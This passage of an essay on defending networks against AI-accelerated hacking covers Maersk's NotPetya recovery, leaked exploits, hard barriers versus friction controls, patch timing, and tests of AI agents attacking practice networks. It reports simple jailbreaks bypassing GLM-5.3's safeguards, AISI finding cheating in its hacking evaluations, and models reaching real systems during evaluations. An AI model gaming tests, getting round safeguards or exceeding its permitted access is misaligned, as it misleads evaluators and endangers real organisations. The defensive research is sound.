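The worst loss was the directory service, which records a network's users and machines and controls what each may access. About 150 servers, called domain controllers, each held a copy and kept it synchronised with the others. These copies protected against the failure of a few servers, but they gave hardly any more protection against NotPetya than a single copy would have, because it could reach all of them over the same network.

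The only domain controller to survive was in Ghana, where a power cut had disconnected the office before the attack. Staff in the UK found it only after phoning hundreds of colleagues around the world. The office's internet connection was too slow to send the data, so one employee carried it to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew it to the UK.

Accounts of Maersk's other backups differ. Powell said that NotPetya was designed to destroy backups kept online. Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025* (2025), based on a talk by another former Maersk executive, reports that the company's storage network, mainframes and Linux machines escaped infection, so the company could recover from backups. These accounts are compatible if the surviving backups did not include the directory. Steinberg and colleagues describe this situation, reporting that the team found backups for most individual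 servers but could not easily recover the logistics data without a domain controller. An organisation therefore needs offline copies of its data and of anything else its recovery depends on.

Even with the Ghanaian copy, the directory took nine days to restore. Powell called this "not good enough" in Zeus News' *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* and set a target of 24 hours. Maersk rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days, but full recovery took almost two months. The company put its costs at $250–300 million, though some staff reportedly thought that was too low.

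### Cracked copies of Cobalt Strike

EternalBlue spread after one sudden release, while Cobalt Strike leaked more gradually. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program that security testers use to imitate an intruder, and criminals have long used unauthorised copies of older versions. According to Microsoft, the attackers who took over more than 80 per cent of the IT system of Ireland's Health Service Executive in 2021 used such a copy. Over two years, criminals used cracked copies to try to infect about 1.5 million devices.

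In 2023 Microsoft, Fortra (the program's owner) and Health-ISAC (a body through which health organisations share security information) began a joint campaign to remove the copies. According to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, a court order let them notify internet providers and national response teams, which helped take the servers behind the copies offline, cutting the criminals off from the computers they had infected. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* warned at the start that the work would take persistence.

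Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reports that, after almost two years, the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike seen in use had fallen by 80 per cent and the partners had seized more than 200 internet domains. The average time between finding a copy and taking it down was less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide. In July 2024, a police operation led by the UK's National Crime Agency reported 690 internet addresses to providers in 27 countries, which took down 593 of them (86 per cent).

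These figures come from Fortra, whose product was being abused, and they count only the copies that someone noticed. They also cover only one tool, so a gang that switched to a different program would improve Fortra's figures without attacking fewer hospitals. Still, the campaign shows that a tool's owner can make leaked copies harder to use years after losing control of them. NotPetya did most of its damage to Maersk in minutes, so a week is a long time for a hospital to wait for a takedown.

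### The Trenchant insider

Peter Williams ran Trenchant, the division of the US defence contractor L3Harris that develops hacking and surveillance tools. According to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he stole eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for up to $4 million in cryptocurrency. Trenchant had meant to sell them only to the US government and selected allies. Williams pleaded guilty on 29 October 2025 and was sentenced to 87 months in February 2026. He admitted that the thefts had cost his employer $35 million.

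*Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) reports that Williams worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency before he sold the exploits. Schneier suggests that long training in a dangerous skill usually brings a moral code, but Williams is a counterexample. His case also shows the limits of vetting, since few employees can have looked more trustworthy on paper.

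The broker, Operation Zero, then sold the tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to a US Treasury statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. The public record does not identify that buyer or any of the buyer's victims.

A set of iPhone exploits called Coruna passed from targeted spying to mass theft in less than a year. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traced it through three groups of users during 2025. In February, a customer of a surveillance company was using it. By the summer, a suspected Russian espionage group was using it against visitors to Ukrainian websites. At the end of the year, criminals operating from China put it on fake finance websites to steal cryptocurrency. Google could not establish how it changed hands but suspected a market in second-hand exploits.

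Coruna may have come from Trenchant too. *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (Schneier, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report in which two former L3Harris employees said that Trenchant had developed at least part of it. Nobody has proved that Williams sold it.

### Leaked exploits and leaked models

These tools are an imperfect analogy for an AI model because they lose value as people install updates. EternalBlue attacked one flaw, and the March patch permanently protected a machine from it. Coruna contained 23 exploits, but none of its attack chains works against the latest iPhone software. The loss of value can be slow, however. In January 2024 Apple fixed one of the main flaws Coruna exploited, and criminals were still exploiting it almost two years later.

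A leaked model can keep finding new flaws. Suppose it finds *r* flaws a month in the software an organisation uses, and each remains usable for *T* months on average. In the long run, the attacker will have about *r* × *T* usable flaws at any time. In a hypothetical case where the model finds two flaws a month and each stays usable for three months, the attacker has about six. Halving the time to patch reduces the number to three, but it never reaches zero while the model keeps finding more. A leaked exploit kit adds no new flaws, so *r* is zero and patching eventually fixes all the flaws it exploits.

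The difference is partly one of degree. Google Threat Intelligence Group points out that Coruna's users also acquired advanced techniques, which they can apply to newly discovered flaws. But they still have to find those flaws and apply the techniques themselves. Williams's contracts with the broker included regular payments for follow-on support, which suggests his buyer expected to need help after the sale. A buyer with a capable model could get much of that help from the model.

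Defenders are in one way better placed than they were with EternalBlue, when Microsoft could not fix the flaw while the NSA kept its exploit secret. With a restricted model, software companies with approved access can search for the same flaws an attacker could find with it, and repair them before or after a leak. Each repair lowers *r* for the attacker. Better models for defenders will also lower it, since the leaked model does not improve by itself. This does little for a hospital whose MRI scanner no longer receives patches.

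Some of what protected people in 2017 would be unreliable against an attacker with such a model. WannaCry had a kill switch, but defenders can't count on finding another. Maersk's Linux machines escaped an attack on Windows, but a model that can write exploits for both would remove much of that advantage. Installing one well-publicised patch was enough to stop WannaCry, but no single patch could block every attack a model might produce. Patching quickly is still worthwhile because it shortens the time during which attackers can exploit each reported flaw.

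The methods used in the campaign against criminal use of Cobalt Strike would partly work against leaked AI models. Authorities cannot take down a model that a criminal runs on a private computer, but they can still take down the servers the criminal uses to control victims' machines, whether a person or a model wrote the attack.

The controls that restricted routes through a network are more durable because defenders don't need to know which flaw an attacker will use. WannaCry couldn't reach an isolated scanner, whether or not the scanner was patched. Isolation would also stop an attacker with a newly discovered flaw in the scanner, provided the attacker had no other path to it. That condition is harder to meet against an AI agent than against WannaCry, which could only repeat one method. An agent that meets a blocked connection can search for one that defenders overlooked, or for a flaw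 in the firewall.

Limiting which machines each login works on also remains useful, even if attackers have a supply of new software flaws. NotPetya's most effective way of spreading needed no software flaw. If an administrator's login works on only ten machines, an intruder can use it to reach only those ten, however they obtained it. Going further requires another login or another flaw, which gives defenders another chance to notice the intrusion.

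Maersk's experience with its directory is the lesson that best applies to leaked AI hacking capabilities, because even a highly skilled intruder cannot erase a disconnected drive over a network. The copy in Ghana was offline by accident, but any organisation can keep copies offline deliberately. It should keep several of different ages, because an intruder who has been inside for weeks may have tampered with the directory before the latest copy was made. It also needs to practise restoring them, since Maersk took nine days even with a good copy.

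## Why some controls keep their value against a stronger attacker

An offline backup protects against skilled intruders as well as unskilled ones. Many other security measures work only because attackers run out of time, patience or money, and AI models let attackers do more with the same amount of each.

### Hard barriers and friction

Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026), published three days after the company announced Mythos Preview, sorts controls by how well they would work against an attacker who never gets tired. Anthropic expects friction controls, which make an attack more tedious, to be much less effective against such an attacker. Its examples are extra machines to pass through, limits on the rate of attempts, services on unusual ports (the numbered channels on which a computer accepts connections) and login codes sent by text message.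 It prefers controls that work "even when the attacker has unlimited patience", such as logins bound to a device, access tokens that expire and the absence of a network path. Anthropic says it ranked its advice by which controls it had seen hold up and which it had seen weaken, but it gives no measurements. It also sells the kind of AI tools that it tells defenders to adopt.

The formula for the chance of a leak among many users also shows why patience matters. If each independent attempt has a chance *p* of getting through, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

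*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose a control stops 99 per cent of attempts, so *p* is 1 per cent. A human intruder who gives up after ten attempts has a 9.6 per cent chance of getting past it, while an agent that makes 500 attempts has a 99.3 per cent chance. Halving *p* to 0.5 per cent lowers the agent's chance only to 91.8 per cent. To keep that chance below 10 per cent, the control would have to stop about 99.98 per cent of attempts. If the defender removes the route altogether, *p* is zero, and *P* stays at zero however large *n* becomes.

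The formula overstates the danger when attempts fail for the same reason. A model that cannot find a flaw in a particular firewall may fail 500 times in much the same way. Suppose half of all systems have no flaw the model can find, and the other half let through 2 per cent of attempts. Attempts still succeed 1 per cent of the time on average, but 500 attempts on each system would break into only about half of them.

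Until recently, few organisations had to worry about a large *n* from a skilled attacker. Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking skills, calls the reason "attacker scarcity" in *Offense at Scale*. A software company with 50 employees rarely faces an expert intruder, because the few experts have more valuable targets. Irregular argues that many security programmes depend on this scarcity without anyone having decided that they should.

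Attempting an attack has become much cheaper. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that one long run against a simulated company network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6. A run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which are both open-weight models. At those prices, 500 runs would cost about $23,000 with GLM-5.2 and $600 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack. But these prices are per attempt, and both open-weight models typically stalled well before the end.

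The table sorts some common controls into the two classes.

| Control | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a service off the internet | Hard barrier | An outsider has nothing to connect to |
| Offline backup | Hard barrier | An intruder cannot erase a disconnected drive over a network |
| Login tied to a hardware key | Hard barrier against password theft | A false website captures nothing that the attacker can reuse |
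| Login code sent by text message | Friction | An attacker can intercept the code or trick the user into revealing it |
| Unusual port | Friction | A scan of all the ports finds the service |
| Extra machines to pass through | Friction | Each one is another machine to break into, which takes time |
| Rate limit | Usually friction | A patient attacker keeps guessing |
| Expiring token | Doubtful | It stops later use of a stolen token, but not immediate use |
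| Segmentation | Doubtful | It closes some routes and leaves others open |
| Patch | Doubtful | It closes one flaw and leaves the unknown ones |

A rate limit can belong to either class, depending on what it protects. An attacker who gets ten guesses an hour can make 87,600 in a year. That gives about a 9 per cent chance of finding a six-digit PIN that never changes, and practically no chance of finding a random twelve-character password. Anthropic's label of "friction" therefore fits a rate limit on the PIN better than one on the password.

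Tokens are digital passes that programs present instead of passwords. A thief who copies a token can use it only until it expires, so one that lasts fifteen minutes is less useful to steal than one that lasts a year. But an AI agent can use a token within seconds of finding it, and an agent that stays on the same machine can steal the next one too. Short expiry therefore works best against attackers who sell or store what they steal.

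Segmentation is the hardest case because whether it is a hard barrier depends on where the intruder is. In the hospital with the isolated scanner, it stops an intruder on the receptionist's computer but not one who has taken over the image archive. The protection depends on how many permitted paths the network's owner has left open. Anthropic calls segmentation "a backstop" and would rather have each service check the identity of whatever connects to it, so that a compromised machine gains nothing from being in the right part of the network.

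A patch is a hard barrier against one flaw. If an attacker has a steady supply of new flaws, patching is more like friction, which slows the attacker more than it stops them, and its value depends on timing.

### The exposure window

If *t*<sub>patch</sub> is the day on which an organisation installs a patch and *t*<sub>exploit</sub> is the day on which a working exploit appears, both counted from the patch's release, the exposure window is

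*W* = max(0, *t*<sub>patch</sub> − *t*<sub>exploit</sub>)

A hypothetical hospital that installs patches after 14 days is exposed for 4 days if criminals have an exploit on day 10, and for 13.5 days if they use a model to get one in half a day.

Faster exploits also make faster patching more valuable. If an exploit appears on day 10, the hospital has no window of exposure if it patches that day, and patching sooner gains nothing. If the exploit appears after half a day, patching on day 10 leaves a window of 9.5 days. Each day sooner that the hospital patches then shortens the window by a day, until it patches within twelve hours and the window is gone.

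The hospital may struggle to patch even at its old pace. Anthropic advises organisations to plan for about ten times as many reported flaws, because more people will search for them with AI. A team that can test and install 40 patches a month will fall behind by 20 a month if 60 arrive each month.

Attackers can sometimes build an exploit before users can install the fix. Developers of open-source software may publish the corrected code before they send out the update, and an attacker can work out the flaw from the correction. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which the open-weight model GLM-5.3 did this for six releases of the Firefox web browser, producing working exploits that needed only one click from the victim, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox has more than 200 million users, according to *The Epoch Brief*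 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

The hospital has little control over this part of the window. Suppose a correction becomes public on day 0, an exploit exists on day 2, the update ships on day 9 and the hospital installs it on day 10. The window is eight days, and the hospital could have shortened it by one day at most. Only the software's developer could have removed the other seven, by publishing the correction and the update together.

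By definition, attackers exploit a zero-day before a patch exists. Suppose criminals begin to use a flaw on day 0, the software's maker learns of it on day 30 and a patch comes out on day 40. A hospital that takes 14 days to install the patch is exposed for 54 days, and one that takes a single day is exposed for 41. The faster hospital is protected 13 days sooner, but both are equally exposed for the 40 days before the patch comes out.

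During those 40 days the hospital must rely on controls such as isolation and restricted logins, which also work against unknown flaws. In a Google DeepMind paper, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) suggest using AI to patch critical infrastructure rapidly, so that attackers with dangerous capabilities still cannot cause severe harm. In the example, AI could speed up the maker's ten-day repair and the hospital's installation. It would shorten the first 30 days only if it found the flaw, or noticed the attacks, before a person did.

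### Layers of defence

Organisations usually combine controls so that an attacker who gets past one meets another. If three layers each stop 90 per cent of attacks and fail independently, the share that gets through all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. Irregular makes a similar economic argument that each layer reduces what an attacker gains from further effort.

Real layers often share something, such as an administrator's account, a directory or a supplier. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that one shared failure disables all three layers at once. The share of attacks that get through rises from 0.1 per cent to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001, or about 2.1 per cent. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would only reduce it to 2.0 per cent, while halving the chance of the shared failure would reduce it to 1.1 per cent. In this example, giving one layer a separate administrator's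 account would help far more than buying another layer. Maersk's 150 domain controllers had a similar problem, because they were synchronised copies with a common weakness.

A strong attacker can also cause several layers to fail together. Suppose 90 per cent of attackers are weak and get past each layer 1 per cent of the time, while the other 10 per cent have a capable model and get past each layer 91 per cent of the time. Each layer still stops 90 per cent of attacks on average, so results for a single layer would not reveal the problem. But the strong attackers get through all three layers about 75 per cent of the time, so about 7.5 per cent of all attacks succeed, compared with the 0.1 per cent predicted by multiplying the layers' average failure rates. These proportions are invented, but they show why an organisation cannot safely multiply rates measured mostly against weak attackers.

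Repeated attempts weaken layers as well. If each attempt has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting through, an agent that makes 500 independent attempts has about a 39 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A stack of friction controls can therefore look very strong against one attempt but fail against a persistent attacker. Adding one hard barrier changes this, provided the attacker has no route around it.

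### The adaptation buffer

Hard barriers take time to build. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why defenders get some time, and why it runs out. A model's performance depends on how much its developer spends on computing and how much performance each dollar buys. Performance per dollar keeps rising because chips get cheaper and training methods improve. The cost of training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

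As AI training becomes more efficient, a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. A given budget also buys more performance, so the biggest spenders keep reaching new abilities first. A dangerous ability therefore tends to appear at a few rich companies, then spread to smaller ones and finally to individuals. Pilz and colleagues call the time before malicious actors obtain it a "critical period" for building defences. In their basic model, everyone trains their own AI, but they acknowledge that theft or publication of weights lets others skip the cost of training and can end the period abruptly.

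The AI policy researcher Helen Toner called this period an adaptation buffer in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). Toner argues that governments can keep track of the most advanced models at any given time, because few companies have the computing power to train them. Restricting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice to hack a power grid, is much harder because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. Toner argues that permanent restriction would therefore become steadily more invasive and less effective, as if a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium until the authorities had to watch everyone with a large plot of land.

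Toner still supports temporary restriction as one of two ways to lengthen the buffer, because it delays the spread of an ability. The other is to forecast dangerous abilities earlier, so that defenders can start before those abilities are in use. Toner admits that the buffer may prove too short, for instance if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* similarly calls restriction brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

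*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the harm from an AI ability while taking as given that it exists and has spread. The paper divides adaptation into three kinds. Avoidance makes harmful use harder or riskier for the attacker, defence makes an attempted attack less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. For attacks on critical infrastructure, its examples include international agreements to prosecute attackers, AI tools that find and patch flaws, and backup power for hospitals. By these definitions, an isolated scanner is a defence and an offline copy of a directory is a remedy.

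Bernardi and colleagues also warn that knowing about a danger does not ensure a quick response. Society took decades to act on smoking after people widely understood its effects. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes a related point about organisations with weak security, citing earlier work showing that a defender who does not respond to an attacker's growing investment will consistently lose. It criticises later studies for comparing AI's benefits to each side without examining whether firms will invest in the defensive ones.

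Open-weight models provide the best measurements of how long the buffer lasts.

- In July 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.
- In October Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reported the gap in the title for GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's index of hacking ability.
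- AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports in December that the gap has broadly held. On three new practice networks, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public in November, performed comparably to a model that Anthropic released in June.

The buffer lasted less than six months for the abilities that Anthropic restricted in April. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived. GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits by itself, and simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. Anthropic competes with the model's developer, but the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

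Defenders with early access used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Finding a flaw helps protect a hospital only if the software's maker repairs it and the hospital installs the repair before criminals find the same flaw. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) applies the same test to society as a whole, where defences have to improve and spread faster than open-weight models improve and reach attackers.

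Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns this race into a formula. A developer gives selected defenders a model first and releases it to everyone after a time *τ*. Defenders finish their preparations at an average rate of *μ* per year, and capable attackers obtain a substitute at an average rate of *λ* per year. The chance that a representative defender finishes before both the attackers' success and the public release is

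*P* = *μ*/(*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e<sup>−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*</sup>)

In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average and attackers need three months, so *μ* is 0.5 and *λ* is 4. A one-year head start then succeeds only about 11 per cent of the time. Extending it indefinitely would barely help, because the chance can never exceed one in nine. With Commey's baseline values, under which defenders need about five months and attackers just over a year, the same head start succeeds about 70 per cent of the time. All these values are assumptions. The formula also assumes that a defender is equally likely to finish in any month, which is unrealistic for a project with a schedule. It still shows that a year of restricted access can help a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how fast defenders work.

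Commey also points out that restriction delays only people who have no other way to get the ability. A criminal group may be able to steal a model or buy access to one while a small hospital waits, so restriction can hold back the hospital more than the criminals. Restriction may still be worthwhile if it keeps the model from many less capable attackers. In Commey's calculations, each of the four release policies, from tight control to open weights, is best under some assumptions.

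An organisation's preparation succeeds if it takes less time than the buffer lasts, so the order of work matters. For example, a hospital might have a five-month buffer and only enough staff for one project at a time. If offline backups take one month, hardware keys three and segmentation twelve, the hospital can finish the backups and keys in four months, but if it starts with segmentation, it will have finished nothing when the buffer ends.

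Each more capable restricted model starts another buffer. Repairing the flaws one model found may do little against the next, which can find others. But a path the hospital removed during the first buffer stays removed during the second, so a barrier it finishes late is still useful.

### Flaws in the barriers

A serious objection to the idea of a hard barrier is that firewalls, login servers and the systems that check hardware keys all run on software, so a model that can find flaws can look for them there too. Strictly speaking, *p* is zero only if the barrier itself has no exploitable flaw, which nobody can guarantee.

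Even an imperfect barrier reduces the number of programs an attacker can try. Suppose an intruder can reach 200 programs on a hospital's network, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of containing a flaw that the intruder's model can exploit. The chance that at least one does is about 87 per cent. If the hospital puts all of them behind a gateway made of five such programs, the intruder's chance of getting through falls to about 5 per cent. The hospital also has five programs to patch urgently instead of 200.

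However, the gateway becomes a shared point of failure. One flaw in it could expose all 200 programs, so attackers have good reason to concentrate on it. Irregular adds that organisations apply controls inconsistently and let them drift as their systems change, so a barrier can also fail because of a forgotten exception, even if its code has no flaws. The drawback is smallest where a barrier removes software from the attacker's route instead of adding it. Neither an unplugged drive nor a service that the hospital has switched off runs a program that a remote attacker could exploit.

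### Friction that raises an alert

Friction controls may also deserve more credit than Anthropic gives them. An attacker who makes 500 attempts gives the defender 500 chances to notice. Suppose each attempt succeeds with a chance *p*, and each failure has a chance *d* of raising an alert that leads staff to shut the attacker out. If the attacker continues until one of these happens, the attacker's chance of success is

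*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

With *p* at 1 per cent and no alerts, the attacker eventually succeeds. If *d* is 5 per cent, the attacker succeeds only about 17 per cent of the time, and if *d* is 20 per cent, about 5 per cent of the time. Monitoring can therefore make a control fairly strong even if an agent could defeat it through repeated, unnoticed attempts.

That result depends on staff acting on the alerts. If they respond to only one alert in ten, *d* falls from 5 to 0.5 per cent and the attacker's chance rises to about 67 per cent. Irregular expects the response to alerts to fail first as attacks multiply, because human analysts cannot keep up with the volume. Anthropic suggests letting a model investigate every alert before a person sees it. That could restore much of the value of friction, provided the model seldom dismisses a real attack.

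The response also has to be fast. If an agent makes 100 attempts between the alert and staff cutting it off, it has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding in that time alone. An attacker who loses one foothold may also come back through another, using what the first attempt revealed about the network.

Alerts don't help against work the attacker does elsewhere. Someone with a capable model can install the same software as the hospital, test exploits on that private copy and attack the hospital only once an exploit works. The hospital sees none of the failed tests. If the prepared exploit has a 50 per cent chance of success, the attacker gets in about 95 per cent of the time, even with *d* at 5 per cent.

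## Tests of AI attackers on practice networks, with and without defences

Researchers can measure how far an AI agent gets inside a network by letting it attack a cyber range, a practice network built to test attackers and defenders. They count the steps the agent completes or the machines it takes over, then add a defence and run the attack again. A hospital, for example, could not allow such tests on its working systems. Many ranges have nobody defending them, so an agent's success there is weak evidence of how it would perform against a defended network.

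### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's practice network "The Last Ones" imitates a small company's network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from the first scan to control of the whole network. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview finished all 32 in 3 of its 10 runs in April 2026, which no model had done before. It completed 22 steps on average, while Anthropic's Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens, when Mythos Preview was still making progress, so an attacker using more tokens might have finished more often.

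A long attack gives defenders many chances to interrupt it. Mythos Preview finished 30 per cent of its runs, about the rate expected if each of the 32 steps succeeded independently 96.3 per cent of the time. A defence that lowered the success rate of each step to 90 per cent would cut finished runs to about 3 per cent. The real effect would probably be smaller, because an agent can retry a failed step or look for a way round it.

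The range on which Mythos Preview was tested had no defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off alerts. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access, and could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

"Cooling Tower" is AISI's range for industrial control systems, the computers that run physical machinery. Mythos Preview did not finish it in April. The model got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the range, so the failure showed little about its ability to attack the industrial part. A newer version of the model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The same article reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs, though gentic.news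 reports 2 of 10.

Such differences may be luck, because each version had only ten runs. The newer version of Mythos Preview finished six of its runs on The Last Ones, and the older version finished three. If the two were equally good, the newer one would still account for six or more of the nine successes about 18 per cent of the time.

The scores may also overstate the models' skill. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. A shortcut that exists only in a test would not help an agent attack a real target such as a hospital, although a criminal could use one that also works outside the test.

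### Zero Energy

AISI deliberately left a weak path into its earlier ranges, but not into Zero Energy, its hardest. It spent five months building Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review the design. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes the range as the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The company has separate directories for its offices, network management and research. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, the network signs or encrypts internal traffic, and each machine runs software that looks for attacks.

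The models began with a connection to the network but no login, and had to gain administrative control of the research division's Windows machines. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the totals as 12 out of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 out of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Twelve successes in twelve runs make a true success rate below about 78 per cent unlikely.

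AISI tested the models with their safeguards against hacking switched off, so the results are closer to what someone with stolen weights could do than to what an ordinary customer could do.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. If an attack that fast began at 6 p.m., it would end before midnight, and one that took GPT-6.2 Astra's median time would end at about 9.20 the next morning. A town council whose IT staff work office hours would have little or no chance to interrupt either attack.

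Besides trying known tools against known weaknesses, the models formed hypotheses about the services they met, designed experiments to test those hypotheses, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." The result led the NCSC to publish *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which is addressed to all organisations.

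Zero Energy still lacked several defences that a well-run company would have. Nobody watched the alerts, and no person or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including Credential Guard, which shields stored logins, because they did not work well on the simulated machines. The systems lacked patches issued from September 2026 onwards. AISI had also misconfigured the router, which let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines.

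This mistake makes the result harder to interpret, because AISI did not plan it and it removed part of the attack that the designers had meant to be difficult. But real networks also have unplanned mistakes, and this one remained after five months of work by specialists, so a hospital that relies on its firewall should expect to have made some mistakes too.

The lack of a security response matters more, because friction controls are much weaker when nobody acts on failed attempts. The range therefore tested only how well a network's design keeps out a capable model, not whether a security team would have stopped the same attack in its first hour.

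Zero Energy was also small, with no real users, no forgotten old systems and no cloud services, although most organisations now rely on cloud providers to check logins. Old systems would probably make an attack easier, while a large cloud provider's login service might make it harder. AISI's engineers did use frontier models in July to look for misconfigurations on the institute's own research platform, but the aim was to find mistakes to repair.

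The table summarises AISI's three ranges.

| Range | What it imitates | Results | Main defences missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Mythos Preview 3 of 10; newer version 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 2 or 3 of 10 | Active defenders, defensive software, any penalty for setting off alerts |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system and the IT around it | Mythos Preview did not finish; newer version 3 of 10 | The same |
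| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted weakness | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra 11 of 11 completed runs; GPT-5.6 Sol none | A security team, any response to alerts, some Windows protections, recent patches |

Another evaluator, Irregular, was more cautious about GPT-6 Astra. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. The two evaluators chose their own targets, so they may not have meant the same thing by "hardened". GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent on Irregular's network attack tasks and 52 per cent on its evasion tasks, compared with 94 and 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The newer model was therefore hardly better at evasion, which Zero Energy barely tested. Despite its scores on Irregular's tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run on Zero Energy,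 which shows how poorly tests of separate skills predict performance in a whole attack.

### AI defenders

AISI has said it plans to test models on ranges with active monitoring and incident response. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with AI agents as the defenders. Without defenders, an attacking agent achieved between 41 and 100 per cent of its objectives across several ranges. The paper reports that adding defending agents, which could change passwords, block connections, stop suspicious programs and set up decoys, reduced this to between 0 and 55 per cent.

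The attacker was always Anthropic's Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model that an organisation can run on its own computers. On two of the four test networks, the researchers hid "flags" that the attacker had to collect within an hour. On the other two, they counted how many machines the attacker gained full control of.

| Network | Defender | What the attacker took | Duration |
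|---|---|---|---|
| 6 machines | None | 6 of 6 flags | 1 hour |
| 6 machines | One agent on one machine | 4 of 6 flags | 1 hour |
| 6 machines | Agents covering every machine | No flags | 1 hour |
| 30 machines | None | 20 of 30 flags | 1 hour |
| 30 machines | One agent on one machine | 18 to 21 of 30 flags | 1 hour |
| 30 machines | Agents covering every machine | No flags | 1 hour |
| Enterprise range | None | 11 of 13 machines | 4 h 11 min |
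| Enterprise range | Opus 4.6 | 6 of 13 machines | 12 h 9 min |
| Enterprise range | alias2-mini | 11 of 13 machines | 4 h 45 min |
| Military range | None | 16 machines | About 48 hours over five sessions |
| Military range | Opus 4.6 | No machines | 6 h 53 min |
| Military range | alias2-mini | No machines | 4 h 39 min |

The 0 to 55 per cent figure covers only the more successful defences. The upper end matches the enterprise range, where the attacker took six machines instead of eleven. An agent guarding one of 30 machines made almost no difference, and alias2-mini did not reduce the number of machines lost on the enterprise range.

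On the six-machine network, an agent secured one web server within five minutes, so the attacker went through an identical, unguarded web server. Covering every machine stopped the attack. A single agent with control of the whole network did this for between $1.31 and $6.41 per run in model use. Separate agents on all 30 machines also stopped the attack, but cost $63 when the defender was Opus 4.6.

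These defenders took 3 to 15 minutes to secure the six-machine network, while an unopposed attacker needed 29 minutes to capture its first flag there. An attacker several times faster might have captured a flag before they finished.

#### The enterprise range

The enterprise range imitated a technology company with about 20 machines. Working alone, the attacker took over most of them using default passwords and passwords that administrators had reused, without exploiting any software flaws. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, also mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed logins.

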